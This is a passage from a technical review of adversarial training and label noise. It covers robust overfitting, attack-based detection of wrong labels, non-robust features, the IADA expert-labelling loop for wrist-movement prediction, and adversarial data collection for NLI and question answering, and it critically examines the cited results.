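They define data quality, q(D), as the average probability that the true distribution gives to an example's label. Their main theorem assumes that the perturbations come from an attack on an ideal classifier, whose outputs are the true distributions. The label noise in the perturbed set D′ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

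$$p_e(D')\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m\,(1-q(D))}{2L}\;-\;\frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

L limits how fast the label's probability can change near an example, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability. The first term grows with the perturbation radius and with the ambiguity of the original images, 1 − q(D), but the other terms can cancel it. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term alone subtracts 0.14, so the theorem may give no guarantee for a small dataset.

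The argument depends partly on what counts as a wrong label. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a perturbation moves 10% of the probability from the original class to others, and they count about 10% of the copied labels as wrong. None would be wrong if they were compared with the labels from an oracle that returned the most likely class. Training may still suffer, because the copied labels teach the model to be certain about inputs that people are unsure how to classify.

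Dong and colleagues use this noise to explain robust overfitting. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes this overfitting as a sharp fall in accuracy under attack at some point in adversarial training, for example after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The fall leaves a wide gap between accuracy on perturbed training data and on perturbed test data. In one of Dong and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%.

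To test the explanation, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept their original labels, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With a perturbation radius of 16/255, the test error fell and then rose again during training. It did not rise for networks trained on the original images or on images with random noise, even at a noise strength of 80/255, which made the test error about as high as the attack did. Poor image quality alone therefore doesn't explain the rise. But adversarial perturbations differ from random noise in more ways than their effect on human labels, so this comparison doesn't show that the labels are the cause. Having people relabel the perturbed images and then training again would be a more direct test.

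Other results fit the explanation. Robust overfitting was weaker at small perturbation radii and when the training set contained only images that a group of models classified with high confidence. In a large network trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data, the error under attack fell, rose and eventually fell again. According to Dong and colleagues, researchers had previously reported this pattern only in ordinary training, often with many wrong labels.

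Their remedy replaces the copied label with a mixture. A network first goes through adversarial training in the usual way, and its class probabilities then help to label the perturbed inputs for a second network:

$$\text{new label}=\lambda\, f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{copied label}$$

The temperature T divides the first network's scores before they become probabilities, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If the probabilities are 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the copied label is "cat", then λ = 0.8 gives a new label of 0.68 cat and 0.32 dog. The program picks the T and λ that best fit the labels of a separate set of perturbed images. The table gives accuracy under attack at the best point in training and at the end.

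| Dataset | Copied labels | Mixture, preset T and λ | Mixture, fitted T and λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 48.76% → 46.33% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 25.77% → 23.58% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 17.86% → 17.18% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

The fitted mixture almost eliminated the drop late in training. Still, someone who kept the copied labels and stopped at the best point would have lost only one or two percentage points.

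The remedy is also least reliable when data are scarce. It relies on a proof that the first network's probabilities come close to the true ones, and that proof requires many training examples in each neighbourhood of the input space. In the one-dimensional example, the first model puts its threshold at 0.45, so it would label inputs between 0.45 and 0.60 as probably class 1, and the second model would learn the same mistake.

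### Copied and human labels on altered digits

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, compared copied labels with human labels. They used Tramèr and colleagues' program to alter 500 MNIST digits so that they resembled other digits. The copied label was that of the original digit, and the human label was the most common answer from ten people who labelled the altered digit.

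Rauter and colleagues then used each set of labels to retrain two networks, one that had previously had ordinary training and one that had trained on PGD examples. They tested the retrained networks on ordinary digits, on 100 PGD examples with ε = 0.3, and on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand. On the hand-altered digits, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the human label.

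| Starting network | Retraining | Ordinary digits | PGD examples | Hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 500 copied labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary | 500 human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD-trained | none | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD-trained | 500 copied labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| PGD-trained | 500 human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
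| Ordinary | PGD examples and 500 human labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Human labels did better than copied ones in every comparison except the ordinary network's accuracy on PGD examples, where both results were below chance. But the fall from 99.9% to 7.9% probably overstates the harm from wrong labels. Guessing would get about 10% right, and many of the copied labels may have been correct, since the program often fails to change a digit's class. Retraining on so few examples seems more likely to have caused the fall. The researchers appear to have used only altered digits in these runs.

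Human labels did not improve the ordinary network's accuracy on the hand-altered digits, which went from 80.0% to 77.9%. One possible reason is that the program alters digits without using the network, so the network may already have classified many of them as people did. For the PGD-trained network, human labels raised accuracy on hand-altered digits by 9 points, but accuracy on PGD examples fell by 37 points.

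Training on both kinds of example at once worked better, with 79.0% accuracy on PGD examples and 71.0% on hand-altered digits. That is 10 points lower than the PGD-trained network on PGD examples and 13 points higher on hand-altered digits. Rauter and colleagues calculate that the jointly trained network does best overall if between 43% and 90% of attacks are invariance-based.

The study used one dataset, one network design and one program for altering the digits. With 100 examples per attack, each digit counts for one percentage point, and the results fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds of joint training, the network scored 87% and 76% on the two attacks, but stopping there would have required knowing the test results. The PGD examples always kept their copied labels, although a person can change the class of some digits within the same radius. The experiment therefore doesn't show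 how human labels would affect results for inputs found by attacking the model.

### How selection concentrates existing errors

A search for a model's mistakes favours examples whose original labels are wrong. If 2% of the labels in a two-class dataset of 10,000 examples are wrong, and the model is wrong on 5% of inputs independently of the label errors, then it is right on 190 of the 200 mislabelled examples and so disagrees with their labels. It is also wrong on 490 of the 9,800 correctly labelled examples. Wrong labels therefore account for 190 of the 680 disagreements, or 28%, compared with 2% of the whole dataset.

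If the model is wrong on only 1% of inputs, the counts are 198 and 98, so wrong labels account for 67% of the disagreements. In general, if η is the share of wrong labels and e is the model's error rate, the share of disagreements due to wrong labels is

$$\frac{\eta(1-e)}{\eta(1-e)+(1-\eta)e}$$

When the model and the labels are equally accurate, half of the model's apparent mistakes are labelling mistakes. This share grows as the model improves. A program that searches outwards from the examples closest to the boundary would take these apparent mistakes first, because the prediction already differs from the label before any perturbation.

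The independence assumption matters. Suppose half of the 200 wrong labels fall on inputs that the model also gets wrong. With two classes, the model then agrees with those 100 labels, so comparing predictions with labels would not reveal them. The other 100 wrong labels account for 20% of the 500 remaining disagreements. The comparison needs predictions for examples that the model did not train on, because a model that has memorised its training labels agrees with all of them.

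The disagreements are useful for cleaning the dataset. In the first case, an expert who rechecked all 680 of them, only 7% of the data, would see 190 of the 200 wrong labels.

### Finding wrong labels by attacking them

In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the attack to test for wrong labels. They count the PGD steps needed to make the model's prediction differ from an example's given label, and call this number κ. If the model's prediction already differs from the label, κ is 0.

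The test depends on how adversarial training treats isolated wrong labels. An ordinary network can memorise a cat mislabelled as a dog by predicting "dog" in a small region around it. Adversarial training also trains the network to give the same prediction throughout the neighbourhood of every example, and the correctly labelled cats nearby usually outnumber the mislabelled one. The "dog" region therefore tends not to form, and a short attack is enough to change the prediction.

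Zhu and colleagues changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. After 100 passes through the data, ordinary training fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, while adversarial training still fitted the wrong labels much less well. Researchers usually find wrong labels by looking for examples with a high loss. When Zhu and colleagues changed 40% of the labels to a neighbouring class, the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples overlapped heavily, but κ still separated the two groups.

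This finding and the claim that adversarial training creates label noise concern different errors, so they need not conflict. Zhu and colleagues placed wrong labels at random among correct ones, so the correct labels nearby could outweigh them. Copying labels across a class boundary produces errors that all go in the same direction, with few other labels nearby.

An unusual example with a correct label can also have a low κ. Zhu and colleagues show an image labelled "deer" with a confusing background and a κ of only 2, while typical images reached 10. Their program therefore changes a label only if κ is low and the loss is high. In a small motion dataset, even that rule could mislabel the only recording of a rare but genuine movement. Asking an expert to check examples with a low κ would be safer.

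In *Attack Can Benefit*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) applied a similar test to photographs of faces labelled with emotions, which annotators often disagree about. They trained a network on the noisy labels in the ordinary way, then attacked every training image with very small perturbations of at most 1/255 per pixel. If the prediction changed within a few steps of the attack, they treated the label as suspect. They then trained new models on the remaining images, used them to relabel the suspect ones, and discarded any images on which the new models disagreed.

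Correctly labelled examples of rare emotions also tend to have high losses, so Zheng and colleagues split the data into common and rare emotions and searched each part separately. On AffectNet-7, a set with seven emotions, a standard network's accuracy rose from 60.34% to 63.37% when the program dropped the suspect images, and to 64.37% when it relabelled them. Splitting the data as well raised it to 65.60%. On RAF-DB, where Zheng and colleagues think fewer labels are wrong, the full method raised accuracy from 86.93% to 89.29%.

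They also tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes. With 20% of labels moved to a neighbouring class, ordinary training reached 55.14% accuracy and their method 57.12%, while all five rival methods for noisy labels did worse than ordinary training. These gains are only indirect evidence that the suspect labels were wrong, because accuracy also depends on the relabelling and the splitting. The photographs come from large collections, but with only a few recordings there may be too few correctly labelled neighbours to expose a wrong label.

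### Why "wrong" target labels can still teach a model

A model can learn to classify ordinary images even when every training label looks wrong to a person. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) chose a target class for each image and perturbed the image slightly until a trained network predicted that class. They then labelled the image with the target, so a picture of a frog might have the label "horse". A new network trained only on these images did well on the original, correctly labelled test set.

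Their explanation is that images contain faint patterns, which they call non-robust features, that predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Let y be −1 or +1, depending on the class, and let f(x) measure some pattern in the image x. The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if the average is still positive after the worst permitted perturbation.

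Suppose an image's true class y is +1 or −1, the object's shape has the value y, its texture has the value 0.1y, and a perturbation can change each by up to 0.2. The worst perturbation reduces the shape to 0.8y but changes the texture to −0.1y, so only the shape is robust. Now suppose each image gets a random target t, also +1 or −1, and both patterns are perturbed towards it. The texture becomes 0.1y + 0.2t, which always has the sign of t, while the shape keeps the sign of y and matches t only half the time. A new network trained on these images with the labels t therefore learns to rely on texture, which also predicts the true class of ordinary images.

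The result should be weaker if every image gets the opposite class as its target. The texture still predicts the new label, but the shape now predicts it too, because each shape always appears with the opposite class's label. A network that learns this pairing will misclassify ordinary images. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) tested both arrangements with ten classes in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. The fixed target was the next class in the list, and guessing would get 10% right.

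| Dataset | Straight-line distance, random target | Straight-line distance, fixed target | $L_\infty$ distance, random target | $L_\infty$ distance, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

When the attack could change only a few pixels, training with fixed targets on MNIST gave an accuracy of 0.71%. This is far worse than guessing, as expected if the network had learned to give each visible digit the next digit's label. Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to images of pure noise. Networks trained on these images with random targets classified 28% to 33% of real MNIST digits correctly without having seen any in training, but the same method did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

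Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on examples x_k that are nearly at right angles to one another. Such a network classifies an input z by the sign of a weighted sum, $f(z)=\sum_k \lambda_k y_k\langle x_k,z\rangle$, where the weights λ_k are positive and ⟨x_k, z⟩ adds up the products of matching coordinates. The perturbation that moves an example most efficiently towards the target t_n is

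$$\eta_n=\varepsilon\, t_n\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\lVert\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\rVert}$$

Each perturbation is thus a faint blend of the whole original training set, with the sign of its target. A new network trained on the perturbed examples, with new positive weights λ′_n, classifies z by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\lVert\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\rVert}$$

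The first term comes from the visible images with their mismatched labels, and it mostly averages out when the targets are random. The second term is the old network's score multiplied by a positive number. The new network therefore tends to agree with the old one, except on inputs that closely resemble a few particular training examples. The theory requires much smaller perturbations than researchers normally use, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts the percentages in the table.

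A target label is the old network's prediction for the perturbed input, so training on it passes the old network's decision boundary, including its mistakes, to the new one. If a labelling function repeats the current model's predictions, the retrained model may score well on ordinary test data without having learned anything new about the true classes. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, when an expert correctly labels the perturbed frog "frog", training discourages the use of faint patterns that do help on ordinary images. This may be one reason why correct labels sometimes lower ordinary accuracy.

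Not every adversarial perturbation contains such patterns. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the target-label result and confirmed an earlier finding that it fails when an attacker chooses perturbations that fool one network but not other copies trained in the same way. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the network returned to the original image's label for 86% of these perturbed images, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

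## What did a training loop with expert labels achieve?

Liu and Liu designed iterative adversarial data augmentation (IADA) for the robot at the assembly bench. A program alters training examples to find inputs that change the model's prediction. An expert labels the inputs that are far from the original example, and the others temporarily keep the original's label. After 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), the model trained with IADA classified 92.03% of the test movements correctly, compared with 81.55% for ordinary training. The gain could have come from the search, from the expert, or from IADA having more labels than the methods it was compared with.

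### One round of the loop

The revised method keeps three datasets: the original examples, the adversarial inputs that an expert has labelled, and the adversarial inputs with copied labels. The model trains on all three, but new searches start only from examples in the first two.

Training pauses at set intervals so that the program can search for adversarial inputs. The program first deletes every input with a copied label. It then takes a root, the example it will search around, from a queue that puts original examples before the inputs found from them and breaks ties in favour of the root closest to the model's decision boundary. A verifier finds the nearest input within ε of the root on which the prediction changes. If that input is more than a set distance d from the root, the program sends it to the expert; otherwise, it copies the root's label. An input that the expert can classify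 joins the second dataset and enters the queue as a new root, and the old root returns to the queue too. After up to C searches, training resumes on the enlarged set.

The one-dimensional example shows why the program deletes the copied labels. The starting examples are again 0.20 (class 0) and 0.70 (class 1), but the true class now changes at 0.64. Here ε = 0.3, d = 0.1 and C = 1, and retraining places the boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes.

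| Round | Root | Input found | Distance | Label | New boundary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0, from the expert | 0.575 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.125 | 0, from the expert | 0.6375 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.6375 | 0.0625 | 1, copied (wrong) | 0.606 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.606 | 0.094 | 1, copied (wrong) | 0.591 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.591 | 0.109 | 0, from the expert | 0.645 | 0.5% |

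The program deletes the wrong label from round 3 before it searches again, but the model still has the boundary that label produced. The next search therefore starts from a worse model and copies another wrong label. By round 5, the boundary is more than d from the root, so the expert sees the input and corrects the error. If the program had kept both wrong labels, the boundary could never have risen above 0.606 again, and at least 3.4% of inputs would have stayed misclassified. Using wrongly labelled inputs as roots would be even worse, because the program could then copy their labels to other inputs.

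Expert labels are permanent, so an expert's mistake does lasting damage and can spread to other inputs. The method also handles uncertainty badly. If the expert cannot classify an input, the program gives it the root's label until the next round, treating an uncertain case as a definite one. In the revised pseudocode, a root leaves the queue for good if the verifier finds no changed prediction within ε of it, even though later retraining may bring a misplaced boundary close to that root.

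If the distance d is at least ε, the expert sees no inputs, and the loop becomes adversarial training on the nearest crossing. If d is zero, the expert sees every input. Ruixuan Liu's master's thesis, *Data-Efficient Behavior Prediction for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), compares this to data aggregation in imitation learning, where an expert labels the situations that a learner gets into.

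### Results on wrist movements

For the thesis, three people each did five LEGO assembly tasks three times, under a camera that recorded about 30 frames a second. The IADA experiment used only one person's three trials of one task. The classifier had a single hidden layer of 32 units.

Liu and Liu compared IADA with ordinary training and with COAP (convex outer adversarial polytope), a certified method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. COAP calculates an upper limit on the loss anywhere within ε of each example and trains the network to lower that limit. This gives a guarantee against small perturbations, but the calculation assumes the example's label holds everywhere in that region.

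Changliu Liu's slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (2023) show a page from another draft of the study. It includes a form of adversarial training that copies every label. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Epochs | Ordinary | Adversarial, copied labels | COAP | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.99% | 82.53% | 77.94% | 82.53% |
| 1,000 | 85.92% | 81.99% | 77.95% | 85.48% |
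| 2,000 | 85.26% | 84.06% | 81.66% | 88.75% |
| 3,000 | 82.97% | 82.31% | 83.95% | 89.52% |
| 4,000 | 82.86% | 68.56% | 83.95% | 90.83% |
| 5,000 | 81.55% | 58.52% | 83.95% | 92.03% |

The copied-label column is the best evidence that the expert mattered. After 5,000 epochs, that method was 23 points worse than ordinary training and 33.5 points worse than IADA. The draft attributes this to wrong labels, which is plausible for wrist movements. Another difference is that IADA started new searches from its expert-labelled inputs, while the copied-label method apparently did not start any from its own. Running IADA with d set to ε would have isolated the expert's contribution.

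IADA's lead over ordinary training depends on when ordinary training stops. The lead is 10.5 points at 5,000 epochs, but ordinary training did best at 1,000 epochs, and IADA's final score is 6.1 points above that peak. Someone using ordinary training would normally stop near the peak if they had separate data to locate it.

The test set was also very small. To within a hundredth of a point, all the percentages in the table fit a test set of 916 inputs, or about half a minute of recording. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten time steps, so they are far from independent. The 10.5-point gap is 96 inputs, or about three seconds of movement, and the 6.1-point gap is 56 inputs, or about two seconds. Each LEGO object had four pieces, so a trial contains only a few reaches, and different predictions on a handful of movements could produce gaps this large.

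Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the spread over repeated runs. The dataset had 42 other trials, which included two other people and four other tasks. The thesis used such data to test a separate model, which predicts where an arm will move next, on unfamiliar people and tasks. It did not test the IADA classifier this way, so the result does not show whether IADA helps with a new worker, which was the reason for building it.

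A smaller radius ε might also have raised COAP's score on the wrist data. In a two-dimensional task described below, COAP failed with ε = 0.1, and Liu and Liu reduced the radius to 0.01. They report no such reduction for the wrist data, where ε was 0.05. If the coordinates were in metres, as elsewhere in the thesis, COAP had to keep its prediction constant while every wrist position moved by up to 5 cm.

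The revised paper adds a second task, predicting a person's intention from images of human-robot handovers. IADA reached 90.93% on this task, compared with 86.53% for ordinary training and 87.73% for COAP. Its lead of 4.4 points over ordinary training was less than half its lead on wrist movements after 5,000 epochs.

### What the expert saw

The thesis mentions only a "human expert" and doesn't state who it was, how many people gave labels or what experience they had. It also doesn't report the number of expert labels for the wrist data or the value of d. It reports no second opinion, so the expert's error rate is unknown.

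Ruixuan Liu describes the labelling as subjective. To make it easier, the program drew each perturbed path on top of the camera image, so that the expert could see the desk and the LEGO pieces. The camera faced downwards and the drawing did not show any movement towards or away from it, so the expert could barely have seen a perturbation that only raised the hand.

The thesis shows nine perturbed movements. The expert gave three of them the same label as the root. The expert relabelled three others, which started from assembling movements, as "reaching" or "retrieving", apparently because the perturbed wrist travelled further. The expert gave no class to the last three. Under the rules of the loop, those three would have stayed in the training set until the next round, one labelled "reaching" and two labelled "retrieving". The nine movements are illustrations, so they don't show how often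 each outcome occurred.

Ruixuan Liu also tried to estimate when the robot should trust a prediction. If δ is the distance from an input to the model's nearest boundary, the confidence is the chance that a random disturbance t is smaller than δ:

$$\text{confidence}=P(|t|\le\delta),\qquad t\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\quad \sigma\approx 0.0167$$

An input 0.033 from the boundary gets a confidence of about 95%. In the thesis's plots, the IADA model made fewer mistakes than the others and was less confident when it made them. COAP's model was highly confident whether it was right or wrong, as expected from a method that pushes the boundary away from every example.

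But the formula describes noise in a single coordinate. With independent noise in sixty coordinates, the chance that all of them move by less than 0.033 is about 6%. Many larger disturbances would leave the prediction unchanged, so 6% is not the right confidence either. The score may still rank predictions usefully, but the robot can't use it as the probability that a prediction is correct.

### When the other methods got extra labels too

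On the wrist data, IADA got expert labels during training, while the other methods seem to have had only the original examples. Any method might improve with more labelled data. Liu and Liu made a fairer comparison on an artificial task where the inputs are points in a plane and one class fills a rectangle and two circles. They gave ordinary training and COAP as many extra points as IADA had added, drawn uniformly from the plane.

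| Starting points and epochs | Points added | Ordinary + uniform | COAP + uniform | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points, 1,000 epochs | about 200 | 95.62% | 98.01% | 97.62% |
| 500 points, 1,000 epochs | about 200 | 94.97% | 95.69% | 95.53% |
| 500 points, 10,000 epochs | about 1,000 | 98.46% | 98.55% | 99.01% |
| 500 points, 50,000 epochs | about 5,000 | 98.99% | 99.39% | 99.51% |

IADA beat COAP with uniform points in the two longer runs and lost to it in the two shorter ones. Its lead after 50,000 epochs was only 0.12 percentage points. In the second run, COAP without any extra points scored higher than both, at 95.89%. Liu and Liu write that IADA had the highest accuracy when they started with 1,000 points, but their table shows COAP with uniform points ahead.

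The comparison with ordinary training is more informative about the search, because the two methods use the same loss and training procedure and differ only in the added points. IADA had the lower error in all four runs. After 50,000 epochs, its error was 0.49%, against 1.01% with uniform points. The chosen points therefore seem to have been more useful than random ones, as the theory of chosen queries predicts. IADA may also have used fewer true labels than the table indicates, since some of its added points may have had copied labels.

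Random variation could still explain the smaller differences. In the first run, adding about 200 correctly labelled uniform points lowered the accuracy of ordinary training from 97.16% to 95.62%. Such data should help on average, so a drop of 1.5 points suggests that a single run can be off by more than most of the gaps in the table. Longer training may have made the results steadier, but there were no repeats to check this.

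By the end of the longest run, IADA had added ten points for every one it started with. A program labelled them from the known shapes, so the experiment tests the search with a perfect oracle. It also favours uniform sampling, because a few thousand random points cover a plane well. For the robot, random lists of sixty wrist coordinates would mostly describe impossible movements, so the equivalent test would put the same labelling effort into more recordings.

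Another experiment in the thesis used a deliberately lopsided set of 500 points. Only 50 belonged to the class inside the shapes, and they covered only one half of each shape. After 5,000 epochs, IADA reached 99.07%, while ordinary training and COAP never exceeded 94%. The plots show the labelled points filling in the missing halves, so a search that starts from points it found earlier can cross a gap in the data if the gap borders existing examples. This time the other methods got no extra labels. Uniformly sampled points would also have landed in the missing halves, and it is unclear how much they would have reduced IADA's lead.

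### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, with 500 training digits and 3,000 epochs, IADA classified 83.10% of test digits correctly, compared with 80.70% for ordinary training and 80.65% for COAP. IADA scored higher than ordinary training in all six runs, by 1.75 to 3.1 points. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.05%, which suggests a test set of 2,000 digits instead of the usual 10,000. If so, the sampling error of each score is a little under one point, and the consistent lead is more convincing than any single result.

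IADA improved accuracy about as much as adding 1,000 ordinary labelled digits. With 1,000 starting digits, it did slightly better (85.55%) than ordinary training with 2,000 (84.85%), but with 2,000 it did slightly worse (87.05%) than ordinary training with 3,000 (87.60%). The program could search from up to 2,000 roots in each round, so it may have added more than about a thousand labels. If it did, labelling more ordinary digits would have worked about as well. The choice of network mattered far more. In Ducoffe and Precioso's experiments, a different small network reached 95.31% with 1,000 randomly chosen labels.

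The expert probably contributed little here. Liu and Liu measured the average distance to the nearest changed prediction, counting it as zero for misclassified digits:

$$p_b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t$$

This average was below 0.017 for every method, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Such a small change almost never turns one digit into another. Liu and Liu found that a much larger share of the inputs were true adversaries on MNIST than on the other two tasks, so most copied labels were correct. In the draft Changliu Liu showed, adversarial training with copied labels also beat ordinary training on MNIST.

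COAP, which was designed to increase the average distance, had the larger one in four of the six runs. In a 2021 workshop abstract, Liu and Liu report that IADA improved the average distance by 107.4% over ordinary training. That figure matches the run with 3,000 digits, where the improvement was largest. They also report accuracy gains of 1.77% on the plane, 3.76% on MNIST and 10.85% on movements. The first two match the relative increases from 97.78% to 99.51% and from 82.45% to 85.55%, which are 1.73 and 3.10 percentage points. The third matches neither measure, since accuracy rose from 81.55% to 92.03%, a relative increase of 12.85% or 10.48 percentage points. It may be a misprint for 12.85%.

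### The claim that the loop finds the true boundary

Ruixuan Liu claims that the added inputs will eventually converge to the true decision boundary and cover all of it, but leaves the proof for future work. In the earlier example of a square with all its roots near the bottom, correct labels never fixed the upper part of the boundary, so a proof would have to assume either roots near every stretch of the true boundary or searches that can spread along it. It would also have to assume that the expert never makes a mistake, because the loop cannot withdraw an expert label.

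No one seems to have independently replicated the wrist experiment. Spiegelman and colleagues used a similar loop but copied every label from the root, so their results don't show whether asking an expert is worth the effort.

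## Does training on adversarial examples written by people generalise?

Liu and Liu's loop depends on measuring how far an altered movement is from its root. Text has no comparable distance, because deleting "not" can change the class while a thorough rewrite may preserve it. In adversarial data collection, people do the searching by writing new examples meant to make a model fail. Other people check the labels, and researchers train a model on the checked examples.

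A model trained on adversarial examples written by people usually gets better at resisting the same kind of attack, but it is much less clear that it improves on text that wasn't written to fool it. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Newer models have long overtaken these, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between kinds of training data are still informative.

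### One round of collection

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected examples in three rounds for natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model reads a context and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). According to one context, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged fighting, which contradicts the context, but the model predicted entailment.

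In each round, a worker receives a context and a target label and writes a hypothesis to fit them. The model classifies the hypothesis, and the worker sees the probability it gave each label. If the prediction matches the target, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it doesn't match, the worker explains why the model might have failed, and two other people label the example. If there is disagreement, a third person also labels it, and the researchers discard the example if there is still no agreement. These checkers can also overrule the worker's label. The researchers then train a new model on everything collected so far, and workers in the next round try to fool that model.

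In this procedure, the writer's intended label serves as the inherited label, and it is often wrong. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. In the second round, these figures fell to 16.6% and 8.1%. The checkers therefore confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round and 49% in the second. This fits the earlier calculation that wrong labels account for a growing share of disagreements as a model improves, although some of the unconfirmed examples may have been ambiguous.

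### Replacing ordinary data with adversarial data

The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples. To test whether these were more useful than the same number of ordinary examples, Nie and colleagues started with about 943,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary NLI datasets, and replaced some of them with the adversarial examples, keeping the total the same. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on validation data, with two figures for MNLI because its validation data come in two parts.

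| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% / 90.6% |
| Part replaced by adversarial data | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% / 90.7% |

Nie and colleagues concluded that adversarial data are more efficient, even for SNLI and MNLI. The table supports the weaker claim that the replacement did no harm on ordinary data. In a second comparison, with smaller training sets, the SNLI and MNLI scores rose or fell by at most half a point.

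The gain on the adversarial examples was large, but the scores for the second and third rounds were still not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A model trained and tested on the hypotheses alone, without their contexts, scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the test sets for those rounds. The full model, trained on all the data with the contexts included, scored 48.9% and 44.4%. Including the contexts raised the scores by only about two points, even though the task is to judge how each hypothesis relates to its context.

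The improvement extended to some tests that other researchers had built. Adding the adversarial data to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by four to five points. Accuracy on negation and on misleading word overlap hardly changed. The numerical gain probably reflects what the writers chose to write, since 38% of the first-round examples that the researchers analysed relied on numbers or quantities. The comparison did not control for the amount of training data, but extra data alone would not obviously improve numerical reasoning more than negation.

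### A randomised comparison in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the method more strictly by assigning writers at random to three groups. Each writer read short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each one and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model. The first two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The 741 writers produced more than 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 passages.

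The researchers made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT experiment. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of questions by the same writers, whether or not the questions had fooled it. The third came from the writers who saw no model. All three had the same number of questions for each passage, so they differed only in how people had written and selected the questions.

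The table shows averages for RoBERTa, calculated from the study's results. The score is the percentage of questions where the model's answer exactly matched the marked answer. The adversarial test sets came from earlier work, and the twelve other sets cover subjects from biomedicine to news. The original training set had 23,100 questions.

| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other test sets |
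|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random, from writers trying to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original set only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original set + fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original set + random, from writers trying to fool BERT | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original set + ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training on adversarial examples written by people helped on adversarial tests but generally not on the twelve other datasets. The main exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected it adversarially.

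On average, most of the harm came from training only on the questions that had fooled a model. RoBERTa scored almost the same on the adversarial tests whether it trained on those questions or on a random selection from the same writers, but on the other tests it scored 4.6 points higher with the random selection. Adding the questions that had fooled a model to the original set was worse than adding nothing. From these results, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the process of trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding.

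The writers' incentives changed the mix of questions. Of the 1,130 validation questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions, presumably because BERT was good at finding dates. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gave the model an unusual mix of inputs, as training on points near a boundary can.

Wrong answers may also have contributed. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's entire output if at least a fifth of the checked examples were wrong, so mistakes by writers with lower error rates could remain. Selecting the questions on which the model disagreed with the writer would concentrate those mistakes, as it did in the label-noise calculation. The study doesn't report error rates for each of the three sets, so it's unclear how much of the 4.6 points these mistakes explain.

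### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

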